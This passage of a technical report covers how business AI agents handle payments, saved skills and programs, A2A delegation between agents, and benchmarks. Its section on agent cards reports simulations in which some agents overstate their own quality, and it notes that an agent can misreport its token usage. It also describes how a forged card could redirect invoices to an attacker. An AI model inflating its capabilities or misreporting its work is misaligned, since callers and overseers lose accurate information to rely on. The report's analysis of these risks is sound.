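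Tool size also affects how much the agent decides. If payment and bookkeeping are separate tools, an agent can do one and skip the other. A single `pay_invoice` tool could check the approval, make the payment and record it, always in that order, using code that the company's programmers have tested. Small tools give the agent useful freedom when it looks up information, but a larger tool is usually better for payments because there is little reason to let an agent vary the order.

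### When a script stops halfway

Suppose the company has kept the two tools separate, and the agent writes a script that pays the supplier for the 38 chairs and then records the payment:

1. The script calls the payment tool, and the bank sends €11,400.
2. The script crashes before it records the payment.
3. The agent receives an error message. It looks in the accounts, finds no payment and runs the script again.
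4. The bank sends another €11,400.

With ordinary calls, the bank's confirmation would have been in the conversation, and the model would probably have taken it into account. Here the confirmation was in the program's memory and was lost in the crash. Even with ordinary calls, if the connection breaks after the bank receives the request but before it replies, neither the model nor the harness has a record of whether the money was sent.

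Some operations are idempotent, meaning that doing them twice has the same effect as doing them once. Looking up an order is idempotent, and so is setting an invoice's status to "paid". Anthropic suggests operations that are safe to retry as good candidates for programmatic calling. A payment is not safe to retry on its own, but the caller can make it safe by attaching a label called an **idempotency key** to the request. The payment service stores the key with the outcome of the first request. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored outcome instead of paying again. In the example, the retried script would get the original confirmation in step 4 and go on to record the payment.

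This only works if the retry uses the same key. If the script generates a random key each time it runs, the bank will treat the second request as a new payment. A key based on the invoice number alone blocks later payments on the same invoice. When the last two chairs arrive and the agent tries to pay the remaining €600, the service finds the old key and either rejects the request or returns the old confirmation, and the supplier doesn't get the money. A key that combines the invoice number with the delivery number avoids both problems. The payment tool should build the key itself, because an agent that rewrites its script after a crash may also rewrite the key. Services may delete old keys after a while, so before a late retry someone should check whether the payment went through.

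Sometimes a retry can't finish the job, and the company has to reverse the steps that are already complete. Within one database this is easy, because a transaction either takes effect as a whole or not at all. But a transaction can't normally cover a bank, a supplier and an accounting system together. In *Sagas*, a 1987 paper about long-running database jobs, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting such a job into steps *T*₁ to *T*ₙ, each of which takes effect separately. Every step that might need reversing gets a compensating step, *C*₁, *C*₂ and so on. If all goes well, the system runs *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ. If it fails after step *j*, the system runs the compensating steps in reverse order:

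*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

For the chairs, the saga could look like this:

| Step | Compensating step |
|---|---|
| *T*₁: Reserve €11,400 in the furniture budget | *C*₁: Release the money |
| *T*₂: Lock the invoice so that nobody else pays it | *C*₂: Unlock it |
| *T*₃: Pay the supplier | *C*₃: Ask for a refund |
| *T*₄: Record the payment | None, as this is the last step |

If the bank rejects the payment because the supplier has closed the account, the software unlocks the invoice and releases the money. Compensating steps like these can fail, so they should be safe to retry too.

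Compensation doesn't always restore the original state. If *T*₄ fails, compensation could mean asking the supplier for a refund, which would be absurd because the supplier is owed the money. Garcia-Molina and Salem also allowed a saga to resume from a saved point and finish, which is the sensible choice once the company has paid.

Some actions have no real compensating step. A company can ask for a completed bank transfer back, but the recipient usually has to agree. If it emails confidential prices to a competitor, it can't take them back once they have been read. It also can't restore a deleted record without a backup.

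An agent's program should therefore leave such actions until every step that might fail or raise a question is complete. It can also pause for a person's approval before taking them. OpenAI's version can pause a program until someone approves a call to an MCP tool, and under the July 2026 MCP specification a server can respond to a call by asking for confirmation. In the chair example, the script should write "payment pending" in the accounts before it contacts the bank. If the script then crashes, the next run will find the entry and can check with the bank before sending any money.

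## Can agents build tools and applications that a business keeps?

Each month the furniture buyer's agent writes a new script to compare 200 invoices with their orders and deliveries, then discards it. If last month's script worked, the company could save and reuse it. The agent wouldn't use tokens to rewrite it, and the accountants would know that March's invoices went through the same checks as February's. But a saved script can go out of date, and any mistake in it repeats every month.

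The company could turn the script into a new tool, such as `check_invoice`, which agents call like any other tool. It could also put the script in a **skill**, a folder of written instructions that may include code, templates and reference documents. The harness shows the agent each skill's name and description, and the agent opens the rest if the task seems to need it. With a tool or a skill, the agent still decides what to do next, whereas in a fixed workflow the steps are set in advance. A small application might add a screen where clerks handle disputed invoices and a database to store their decisions.

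Researchers first tried the idea in a game. *Voyager* (2023) describes an agent that explored Minecraft and saved programs in a library, which it could then use to solve new tasks in a new world. In the same month, *Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (2023) proposed saving money by having a strong, expensive model write a Python function for one kind of request and a cheaper model use it for later requests of that kind.

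### Do self-written skills help?

Skills that people write usually help a lot. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks from areas such as science, finance and office work. Skills curated by human experts raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. For three of the combinations, the researchers also had one agent write skills for each task and a fresh agent attempt the task with only those:

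| Share of tasks passed | No skill | Self-written | Human-curated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Agents did worse with the skills they had written themselves than with no skills, but the content of the skills was not always the reason. Li, Liu and colleagues audited 12 runs with Codex and Gemini and found that in 10 of them the agent never opened the skill.

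Finance tests suggest that the content of self-written skills is a problem too. In *FinSkillBench* (2026), nearly all the agents did load the skills they had written, but those skills rarely made them more accurate. *Knowledge or Calculator?* (2026), which covers the same three areas of finance, reports a mean score of 0.366 without skills, 0.371 with self-written ones and 0.528 with curated ones. The curated skills helped most in portfolio construction and risk management, where they contained tested code for the calculations. In fundamental analysis the gain was only 0.054. Much of the curated skills' value therefore seems to come from the tested code.

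Saving a skill without checking it can lead later agents to repeat a method that worked only by chance. *FlashScript* (Sabouri, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that asked an agent to compare percentage growth. The agent compared totals instead, which happened to give the right answer, and its run was turned into a skill. Later agents that followed the skill got 67% of such tasks right, compared with 87% for agents without it.

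Agents do much better when they can test their skills and revise them. In *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an agent studied its failed attempts, wrote up to four improved versions of a skill, ran each against automatic tests and submitted it to a separate reviewing agent. On 83 SkillsBench tasks, GPT-6 Luna passed 60.7% with the resulting skills and 42.9% with skills it wrote without this process. It passed 56.4% with human-curated skills and 45.5% with none. Refining each skill took about 8.7 million input tokens.

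That result shows that agents can write good skills, but the average gain hides weaker results in finance and office work. On the nine finance tasks, the refined skills scored 26.7%, below both the human-curated skills (37.8%) and no skill at all (28.9%). On office work, they only matched the human-curated skills. Nine tasks are too few to be conclusive, but average scores alone don't give a company good reason to expect the same gain in its accounts department. The company also needs reliable tests, which for invoices could come from past cases where the accountants agree on the right answer.

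### Using the model once

An agent that loads a skill still reasons through the task on every run. The alternative is to have a model write an ordinary program once, test it, and then run it without the model. If a step requires understanding language, such as reading a scanned invoice, the program can call a model for that step alone. *Blueprint First, Model Second* (2025) divides the work similarly, with code setting the order of the steps and the model working within them.

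*Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 5,680 invoices with poor scans and many different layouts. Several of the researchers work for XY.AI Labs, a vendor. A program that used only fixed text patterns read 20.3% of key fields correctly. A program that called Claude Opus 4.5 to extract the fields reached 80.0%, the same as sending the whole job to the model every time, and its median time was 2.7 seconds instead of 6.3. So code can handle the routing without losing accuracy, but a model is still needed to read the invoices. One wrong field in five is far too many for automatic payment. The program would have to check that the lines add up and that the bank account matches the supplier's record, and send anything doubtful to a person.

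The clearest evidence on repeatability comes from Sabouri and colleagues, who used 120 data analysis tasks of 12 kinds. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a skill and a program for each kind, and the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did the work, including any model calls inside the programs. Each task ran three times:

| | Agent | Agent with skill | Saved program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks correct in all three runs | 79% | 96% | 100% |
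| Same tool calls as in the first run | 72% | 97% | 100% |
| Input tokens per run | 21,986 | 23,138 | 321 |
| Seconds per run | 4.3 | 4.4 | 1.5 |

When one request combined several of these tasks, the agent with skills often mixed them up, and its accuracy fell to about 23%, while the programs stayed correct. The accuracy gap would probably be smaller with the best current agents, because stronger models than Haiku make fewer mistakes. The gap in token use should last longer, because an agent has to reread its instructions and history at every step.

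### Cases the program didn't expect

A saved program, like a one-off script, handles only the cases its author anticipated, and an agent that writes one from past work may have seen very few cases.

García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues measured this in AppWorld, the simulated world of everyday apps (*Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution*, 2026). They gave an agent the records of successful runs and had it write a program from them. For requests like "move my wake-up alarm 40 minutes earlier and disable the rest", a program based on one run solved only 4 of 10 new cases, because it treated details of that run, such as whether the alarm moved earlier or later, as part of the procedure. When the agent had three runs to compare, it wrote a program that solved all ten. But every request in the test had also appeared, with different data, in the full set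 of runs, so the test shows little about how such programs handle new kinds of request. For example, a program based on three invoices with complete deliveries would still have no rule for an incomplete one, such as the delivery of 38 chairs.

Systems differ in how they handle a failure. In *PlanCompiler* (2026), if a program fails, it stops, and no model tries to repair it. *PreAct* (Li, 2026) saves programs that operate apps through the screen, and each program checks that the screen looks as expected before it acts. If an unfamiliar window appears, an agent takes over and finishes the task. When nothing unexpected happens, the saved program runs 8.5 to 13 times faster than the agent.

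This works well for exceptions that a check catches. The short delivery might go undetected if the program never compares the invoice for 40 chairs with the delivery record. The program would then pay €12,000 without an error message, and do the same next time.

PreAct also tests each program before saving it. It resets the app, runs the program from the start and has a separate evaluator confirm that the task is done, since a program can press every button and still leave a form unsaved. When Li switched this test off, faulty programs accumulated and repeated runs got worse. To test payment programs this way, a company would need a test system with no real money in it.

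### When does a saved program pay for itself?

García-Carrasco and colleagues calculate that a program pays for itself after *C*/(*a* − *r*) runs, where *C* is the cost of creating it, *r* is its cost per run, and *a* is the cost per run of the agent it replaces. In their three tests, this took 31 to 50 runs. Trooskens and colleagues counted tokens instead of money and reached break-even after about 17 runs on a simpler kind of task.

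Those figures cover only the use of models. García-Carrasco and colleagues spent between 6 and 13 US cents on each program, less than the cost of a minute of an accountant's time. In a company, most of the cost is likely to be the people who test the program and keep it working. Exceptions that go back to the agent cost money too. If they make up a share *q* of the runs, the number of runs needed becomes

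*N* = *C* / (*a* − *r* − *qa*)

Suppose the agent costs €0.20 per invoice, the program costs €0.01, and one invoice in ten goes back to the agent. Using the program then costs €0.03 per invoice on average (0.01 + 0.1 × 0.20), which saves €0.17. If having the model write the program costs €5, the program pays for itself after 30 invoices. If the business also spends €595 on an employee to prepare tests and review the code, it takes about 3,530 invoices.

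Upkeep costs another €40 a month. A company with 2,000 invoices a month saves €340, or €300 after upkeep, and recovers the €600 in two months. The furniture buyer has 200 invoices a month and saves €34, which is less than the upkeep, so the program never pays for itself. The buyer may still want the program because auditors prefer a process that treats identical invoices identically, and because someone would also have to check the agent's work, a cost this calculation leaves out.

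### Is the code good enough to keep?

A program can pass its tests and still not be good enough for the people who have to maintain it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, looked at code changes that agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The projects' maintainers would not have accepted about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests. METR doesn't treat this as a fundamental limit, because the agents had no chance to respond to feedback, as a human programmer would.

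Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) scores AI models' code changes by the standards of project maintainers. More than 20 open-source developers each spent over 40 hours per task writing problems and marking criteria for projects they maintain. A change that fails a blocking criterion scores zero, and the rest get a weighted score for quality. Claude Opus 5.5 led at the launch in October with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. Because the scores are weighted, they don't show what share of the changes maintainers would accept.

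Many of the criteria test whether the agent is thorough. A user may report a bug in one place when the same bug exists elsewhere, and a good programmer would fix both. In the invoice program, an agent might fix a rounding error in the code for invoices but leave the same error in the code for credit notes.

The benchmark is harder than most of what the furniture buyer needs, since its tasks involve large changes to large projects. Code that people have approved is not always sound either. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's final reference solution differed from the project's own, and its reviews often found cases that the original programmers had missed. In one project, an auditing agent found a security hole. It would therefore be unfair to compare agents with a flawless programmer, but code that moves money needs a review whether a person or an agent wrote it.

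There is less evidence on upkeep. Trooskens and colleagues measured cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent routes through a piece of code. It averaged 23.8 for their generated programs and 8 for human code. More routes mean more cases to test and more places to look when something breaks. Their security scanner caught 15 of 20 programs with known kinds of flaw and raised no false alarms on 20 safe ones, so a clean scan is useful but doesn't prove that a program is safe. The tests are small and the model dates from 2025. None of these studies followed an agent-written program through years of changes to the systems around it, and such changes are usually what make maintenance expensive.

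### Decisions for each saved asset

Every saved program or skill needs an **owner**, a named person who is told about failures and can switch it off. Without one, the company will learn about the invoice checker's failures from its suppliers. The checker's owner should probably be someone in accounts who can call on a programmer.

The owner's first job is to collect tests. These should include ordinary invoices, the 38 chairs, a duplicate invoice and a changed bank account, each with the answer the accountants want. The agent that writes the program shouldn't see all the tests, or it may write code that handles those examples and little beyond them. Sabouri and colleagues recommend testing the code and the model calls in such a program separately. Ordinary tests suit the code, while each model call needs many trials because its answer can vary.

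A business also has to decide who may release a program and what review it needs first. The risk of releasing unreviewed code is easy to overlook with skills, which look like documents but can contain code. Tao and colleagues warn that an agent may activate a skill and run its scripts without asking the user. They advise people to review what each skill does and when agents will load it before using it.

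Each release should have a version number, and the accounts should record which version handled which invoice. If version 3 turns out to ignore credit notes, the company can find the affected payments and go back to version 2. The record should also include any model the program calls, since replacing the model can change the results even if the code stays the same.

Finally, the owner needs a plan for **retirement**. Suppose the purchasing system's API changes, so that the field for the quantity delivered now returns the quantity ordered. The program reads 40 instead of 38 and pays the full €12,000. If the new API had removed the field, the program would have crashed, which is much better. With a list of the APIs that each asset uses, the owner can see what to retest after a change. Nightly tests against the live purchasing system's read-only functions can catch unannounced changes. Once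 a skill is obsolete, the owner should delete it from the library, because an agent that searches by description can't tell that the accountants stopped using it.

### What outlives the program

Much of this care may seem unnecessary if a model can write a program for a few cents, because the company could have an agent write a replacement whenever something changes.

If a program only reads data to produce a report, having an agent write it again may well be easier than repairing it, as long as the company keeps the tests and a clear description of the job. García-Carrasco and colleagues had their agent write a program three separate times for each of three kinds of request. The nine programs differed in structure and had between 13 and 20 steps, but each solved all ten of its test cases. Each took three to five minutes to write.

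The invoice checker also writes to the accounts, and those records have to last for years. Suppose the old program marked an invoice "paid" once the company had paid for everything delivered so far. A new program might treat "paid" invoices as closed, so it would not pay the remaining €600 when the last two chairs arrive. Both programs could pass tests that start with an empty database.

The idempotency keys that prevent double payments raise the same problem. If the old program built each key from the invoice number followed by the delivery number, and the new one reverses them, the bank won't recognise a retry of an old payment and may send the money again. An agent can safely rewrite the code that compares quantities, but the meaning of each status, the format of the records and the rule for building payment keys should stay fixed unless someone plans the change and converts the old data.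 Before switching programs, the company should run the new one on a copy of its real accounts, including the half-finished orders.

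## How does one agent ask another for a capability it lacks?

The furniture buyer's agent can look up orders, write a script or run last month's saved program, but it still can't answer every question. Suppose the buyer is in Germany and the supplier that bills in złoty is in Poland. The supplier's latest invoice is for 10,000 złoty plus 2,300 złoty of Polish value-added tax (VAT). When a business in one EU country sells goods to a business in another, the seller normally charges no VAT and the buyer accounts for the tax at home. This applies only under certain conditions, including proof that the goods crossed the border. The buyer's agent doesn't know how to check those conditions, but a tax firm offers an agent that does.

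### The Contract Net

Researchers were working on this kind of handover long before language models. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, described how computers in a network could share out work much as businesses do, with contracts. The computer with a task to hand out is the manager, and the one that does the work is the contractor:

1. The manager announces the task, with a short description, the conditions a contractor must meet, the information it wants in a bid, and a deadline.
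2. Each suitable computer ranks the announcements it has received and, once idle, bids on the one it prefers.
3. The manager compares the bids and awards the contract.
4. The contractor does the work and reports the result, with interim reports if the manager wants them.

Smith simulated a network of sensors that maps road traffic. The manager asked for sensors in its area, computers replied with bids listing their position and equipment, and the manager picked a set that covered the area. The sensor computers also chose among managers, waiting for the nearest one. A manager that already knew the right contractor could award the task directly, without requesting bids, and the contractor could refuse and give a reason.

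The bids in that simulation contained no prices. Vidal, in *Contract Net Task Allocation*, notes that the standard protocol doesn't specify how much to bid, and offers marginal cost as a simple option:

bid = *c*(*T* + *t*) − *c*(*T*)

Here *T* is the work the contractor already has, *t* is the new task and *c* is the cost of doing the work. If a tax agent can check ten invoices for €20 and eleven for €20.50, it bids 50 cents for the eleventh.

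The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard that lets an agent hand a task to another agent whose inner workings it cannot see. It covers direct awards, refusals, reports and early cancellation, but not announcements or bids. The application must find and choose between candidates, usually from descriptions that the agents' owners publish in advance. Unlike a bid, such a description doesn't show whether an agent is busy today or could do this job cheaply. Developers can build an auction on top of A2A, for instance by asking three tax agents for quotes. MCP has no bidding either, because the application calls a tool on a server it is already connected to.

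### One request under A2A 1.0

An agent that accepts tasks through A2A has an agent card, a machine-readable file that describes it. According to the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, clients can find the card at a fixed address, `/.well-known/agent-card.json` on the agent's web domain, or get it from a registry or their own settings. The card gives the agent's name, version and login requirements, and lists its skills. (These are advertised abilities, unrelated to the folders of instructions in the previous section.) The tax agent's card might contain this one:

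```json
{
  "id": "check-invoice-vat",
  "name": "Invoice VAT check",
  "description": "Checks whether an invoice between EU businesses charges the right VAT.",
  "tags": ["vat", "invoices", "eu"],
  "examples": ["Should this Polish supplier have charged us VAT?"]
}
```

The optional examples show a model what kind of request the agent expects. A skill has no parameter schema, so the caller writes its request in its own words and can attach files or structured data.

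The card also lists the agent's interfaces in order of preference. Each has an address, a protocol version and a message format. The client uses the first interface it supports. This choice shouldn't affect the result, because every interface has to offer the same functions.

The VAT question could then go like this:

1. The invoice agent sends a message that asks whether the VAT is correct, with the invoice attached as structured data.
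2. The tax agent creates a task, gives it an identifier and returns it in the state `SUBMITTED`. When work starts, the state changes to `WORKING`.
3. The tax agent needs to know whether the chairs left Poland. It changes the state to `INPUT_REQUIRED` and attaches the question. The invoice agent checks the delivery record and replies, quoting the same task identifier, that they went to a warehouse in Germany.
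4. The tax agent now wants to see the transport documents, which are in the buyer's files. It changes the state to `AUTH_REQUIRED` and explains what access it needs. Someone in the finance department grants read access directly to the tax firm.
5. The tax agent finishes the check and sets the state to `COMPLETED`. The task now contains an artifact, A2A's term for a result, which gives the VAT due to the supplier as zero, the amount to pay as 10,000 złoty, and the reasons.

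By default, the access key in step 4 doesn't pass through the invoice agent. If the invoice agent is working for another agent, it can set its own task to `AUTH_REQUIRED` and send the request to that agent, and so on until the request reaches someone who can grant it.

A task can also end in three other ways. `REJECTED` means the tax agent won't do the job, perhaps because it doesn't cover Poland. The agent can decide this even after starting. `FAILED` means an error stopped the work, and `CANCELED` means the task ended early. A finished task can't be reopened, so a follow-up question starts a new task, which can share a conversation identifier with the old one.

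Unless the client asks for an immediate reply, its request stays open until the task finishes or needs something. In *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, Ghumare (2026) says this default is sensible for a five-second answer but bad for a twenty-minute job. For slow work, the client can check the task from time to time, keep a connection open for updates, or give the tax agent an address to send them to. A client that loses its connection may miss messages, which is one reason results belong in artifacts.

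### What the caller can't see

A2A treats the other agent as opaque. As Ghumare explains, the caller doesn't get access to its tools, memory, model or plan. The tax agent might consult an official database, a table of rules from 2023 or a third company's agent, and the invoice agent would see the same states in each case. The tax firm can therefore keep its methods private and change its model without breaking anyone's software, but the buyer can't inspect the method before relying on the answer.

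An MCP tool hides its code too, so the difference is in how much the caller specifies. A tool such as `check_vat_number` has a parameter schema and does one thing, and developers can test it on numbers they know to be valid or invalid. With A2A, the caller describes what it wants, and the other agent decides on the steps, asks questions and may take hours. The protocols overlap, because a model can run behind an MCP tool, and MCP servers can now ask for confirmation or return a handle for a slow job. The A2A specification treats the two as complementary, and the tax agent may well use MCP tools for its own lookups.

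A tool is better when the inputs are known in advance and ordinary software can produce the answer, as with looking up an exchange rate or checking whether a VAT number is valid. The VAT question, however, is a reasonable case for an agent because the information needed at each step depends on what the previous step found.

### Can an agent trust another's description of itself?

An A2A card has no standard field for price, speed or measured quality. *LDP* (2026) proposes a card with all three, plus the name of the underlying model, so that a caller could send easy work to a cheap agent and hard work to a strong one. *COALESCE* (2025), a design for agents that outsource tasks to each other, also starts from each agent's self-reported profile.

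Relying on self-reported quality gives more work to agents that inflate their scores. In *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, Prakash (2026) simulated ten agents whose true quality ranged from 0.45 to 0.95. Seven reported their quality honestly, and three overstated it by 0.35 to 0.45, which gave them the highest claimed scores. Over 100 tasks, choosing the agent with the highest claimed score gave an average quality of 0.55, compared with 0.68 for choosing at random and 0.95 for choosing by true quality.

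The result follows almost directly from the set-up, since choosing the agent with the highest claim will always pick an exaggerator if the exaggerators claim the most. When Prakash varied the share of dishonest agents, the size of their exaggerations and the size of the pool, trusting the claims did worse than choosing at random in only 10 of 36 combinations. It could still do better than choosing at random when there were few exaggerators or the exaggerations were small.

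Prakash also ran a much smaller test with real models, using Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku and a version of Haiku restricted to answers of one or two sentences. The restricted version had the highest claimed score. On ten tasks judged by Sonnet, trusting the claims scored 8.90 out of 10, while choosing at random scored 9.30. Always choosing Sonnet, the best model, also scored 9.30, so these tasks barely separated good agents from bad ones.

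Nobody seems to have compared a large sample of real agent cards with how the agents perform. The evidence on tools gives some reason for caution, because inflated descriptions led even strong models to call the tools. Skill descriptions on agent cards are the same kind of text, and Ghumare says their examples are "closer to product copy than to documentation".

Measured results are a better basis for the choice. The benchmark *DecisionBench* (2026) lets an agent hand part of its work to any of ten other models. One version shows the agent each model's pass rates on particular skills and instructs it to delegate only where another model is materially better and the gain is worth the cost. The furniture buyer could compile similar figures by sending each candidate tax agent 30 old invoices whose correct VAT treatment the accountants already know. It would have to repeat the test periodically,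 because the tax firm can change its model without telling anyone.

### Do two agents do better than one?

In principle, the buyer could give its own agent the tax rules and lookup tools instead of asking another agent. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran the broadest comparison of single agents with teams. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, either as a single agent or in four kinds of team. In one kind, the agents worked separately and software joined their answers without comparing them. In the other three, a coordinating agent handed out the work, the agents debated among themselves, or both. Every set-up had the same tools, prompts and limit on total steps.

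| Type of task | Best team compared with one agent | Worst team compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | +9% | −35% |
| Everyday business tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | +2% | −19% |
| Software repairs | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

These are relative changes. On everyday business tasks, for example, the success rate rose from 62.9% for a single agent to 66.4% for the best kind of team.

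The financial tasks split easily into parts that agents could research at the same time, such as company filings and news, but the Minecraft tasks didn't. To make one kind of wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the wall. The coordinated team assigned the recipe, inventory and crafting to three different agents, although only the crafting was necessary, and used up its limited steps on messages. Checking an invoice is closer to the Minecraft tasks, since each lookup depends on the one before.

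Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to hurt performance once a single agent succeeded more than 45% of the time. If that holds for newer models, it is a reason to expect less from teams now, because single agents have improved a great deal since the 2025 models in the study. But the 45% figure is a rough guide at best, because the full statistical model explained only about 37% of the variation in performance. The study also estimates that separate agents without a check amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under a coordinator. Those figures measure extra work in the agents' logs, though, and errors rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3 when measured by failed tasks.

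Newer models show the same pattern on business software. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compares one agent with a pair, in which the first plans and the second carries out the plan, on 729 tasks in systems such as ServiceNow and GitLab. Both set-ups used the same model and tools:

| | Tasks completed | Cost per task | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, one agent | 72.7% | $0.56 | 53 |
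| Claude Sonnet 4.6, pair | 74.8% | $0.80 | 92 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, one agent | 78.7% | $1.22 | 77 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, pair | 78.8% | $1.41 | 119 |

Adding a second agent made Opus slower and more expensive, with almost no other effect. Adding one to Sonnet raised its score by two points and its cost by 43%, while switching to a single Opus agent instead raised the score by six points and slightly more than doubled the cost.

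Part of the problem is that agents lose information when they write to each other. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) tests questions that require several linked facts. With the same allowance of reasoning tokens, single agents matched or beat teams. The paper explains this with the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory. If *X* is everything the first agent knows, *M* is its message and *Y* is the answer that the second agent works out from the message alone, then

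*I*(*X*; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *M*)

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. If the invoice agent leaves out where the chairs went, the tax agent can't recover that fact by thinking harder. It can ask, though, which is what `INPUT_REQUIRED` is for, or look the fact up if it has access. The inequality no longer applies in this form once the second agent has information of its own.

None of these results settles the VAT question, because the tests give the single agent everything the team has. That is a fair way to test teamwork, but it leaves out cases where the other agent has data, a licence or expertise that the caller can't get. A buyer that can get the capability should usually add it to its own agent. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) found that one agent with a library of skills performed nearly as well as a team, while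 using far fewer tokens and causing less delay. The agent chose badly once many of the skills were easy to confuse, but grouping them into a hierarchy helped.

### What an open request leaves unsettled

Suppose the buyer has decided to use the tax firm's agent. A `COMPLETED` task shows only that the agent has marked the job finished. If the agent is wrong about the VAT, the buyer either pays 2,300 złoty it doesn't owe or withholds money it owes the supplier.

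An artifact is easier to check if the request specifies what it must contain. The invoice agent could ask for the rule that applies, the evidence for each condition and the amounts as separate fields. Ordinary software can then recalculate the total and check the VAT numbers, and an accountant can read the reasoning for large invoices. A second tax agent could give another opinion, but if both run on the same model they may well make the same mistake. Because the agents are opaque, the buyer can't find out whether they share a model.

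Prakash proposes attaching a **delegation contract** to each task that sets an objective, success criteria, a budget, a deadline and a limit on further delegation. When the result arrives, the caller's software checks the budget and deadline. If the result broke the terms, the software either rejects it or accepts it and logs the violation. In one example, an agent with a budget of 6,000 tokens uses 8,200, and the software reports the violation only after the tokens have been used. Prakash acknowledges that an agent can misreport its usage, and that software can't check the success criteria because they are free text.

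Payment needs a separate arrangement because an A2A task has no standard field for a price. For regular work, an ordinary contract between the buyer and the tax firm is probably enough. For purchases from strangers, a related standard called the Agent Payments Protocol can record evidence of the user's consent. A2A allows agents to detect duplicate messages by their identifiers but doesn't require it, so if the connection breaks and the invoice agent resends its question, the buyer could pay for two checks. The invoice agent should look for an existing task before resending.

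The tax agent may also **delegate again**, say to a Polish specialist. Smith's contractors could do this too, but when a manager ended a contract, its outstanding subcontracts also ended. Under A2A, the invoice agent has only the identifier of its own task, so it can't tell who else has received the invoice or whether they stopped work after a cancellation. Prakash's contracts include a maximum depth of delegation, but the software doesn't enforce it. Each result can also list the agents that handled it, but an agent could leave a name off the list. For confidential documents, the buyer therefore needs a written agreement on who may see them. Each handover also raises the question of whose permissions the next agent uses.

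### What a signed card proves

A false card can do a lot of damage because the client relies on it before establishing any trust. *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for the agent-building framework AG2, explains that someone who alters or replaces a card could remove a login requirement or redirect requests to another computer. The buyer's invoices would then go to the attacker.

A2A lets the owner of an agent sign its card. The signing software puts the contents into a standard form, so that spacing and field order don't matter, and computes a signature with a private key. The client puts the card it received into the same form and checks the signature with the matching public key. If any skill or address has changed, the check fails.

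A valid signature proves that the holder of the key signed exactly this card. To learn who that is, the client needs a trustworthy source for the public key. The signature can include an address for the key, but an attacker who writes a false card can also supply a false key. The client should therefore accept only addresses or keys it already trusts.

Even then, the signature covers only the card. An owner can sign a card that exaggerates an agent's skills, and the signature stays valid if the tax firm replaces the model behind the agent with a worse one. Prakash suggests labelling each quality score by its origin, to separate an agent's own claims from scores that the caller's software observed or an outside evaluator measured. That would help, but someone still has to run the evaluations, and the proposal doesn't yet include a system for signing or expiring them. Signing cards is also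 optional in A2A, and in AG2 the developer has to turn on both signing and signature checking.

### Declared support and actual use

Google released A2A in April 2025 and handed it over to the Linux Foundation two months later. The first stable version, 1.0, came out on 12 March 2026. On 17 August the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP.

Declared support for A2A has grown quickly. The Linux Foundation's press release of 9 April, *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026), counts more than 150 supporting organisations, up from just over 50 a year earlier. It also counts more than 60 for the Agent Payments Protocol. Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026), from the same month, gives a lower figure of "over 100 technology companies", perhaps because it leaves out other kinds of organisation. Support can mean anything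 from offering a working product to allowing the use of a logo.

Working software is better evidence. Microsoft and Amazon have built A2A into their cloud platforms for agents, and on 28 April Microsoft (2026) announced that its Agent Framework could use version 1.0 to call other agents and receive calls from them. Developers can use the protocol without implementing it themselves, but this doesn't show how many do.

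There is much less evidence that A2A is actually used. The Linux Foundation reports live deployments in supply chains, finance, insurance and IT operations, but doesn't say how many agents, tasks or companies are involved. The project's code had about 25,000 stars on GitHub by August, which measure developers' interest. MCP's download figures come closer to measuring use, though they are imperfect. The most informative figure for A2A would be the number of tasks that agents send to agents at other companies, since a company that runs both agents can connect them in simpler ways.

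## How reliably do agents complete business processes?

Before the furniture buyer gives its agent access to the bank account, the company needs to know how often the agent would pay the right amount and whether it would follow the rules. Testing this with real money would be too risky, so researchers build simulated companies and give agents jobs in them.

### How a test works

A test based on the chair invoice would have four parts:

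1. A simulated company system, with an order for 40 chairs, a delivery record for 38, and tools that read and change the records.
2. A written policy, for example that the company pays only for goods received and that a manager approves payments above €10,000.
3. A task, such as "please deal with this invoice".
4. The correct final state of the database, which the agent can't see. Here it would contain one payment of €11,400 and a matching entry in the accounts.

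When the agent finishes, software compares the database with the correct one.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on customer service, with 115 tasks at an online shop and 50 at an airline. A second language model plays the customer and reveals the request gradually during the conversation. The agent passes only if it leaves the database exactly as expected and gives the customer any figures they needed, with no partial credit.

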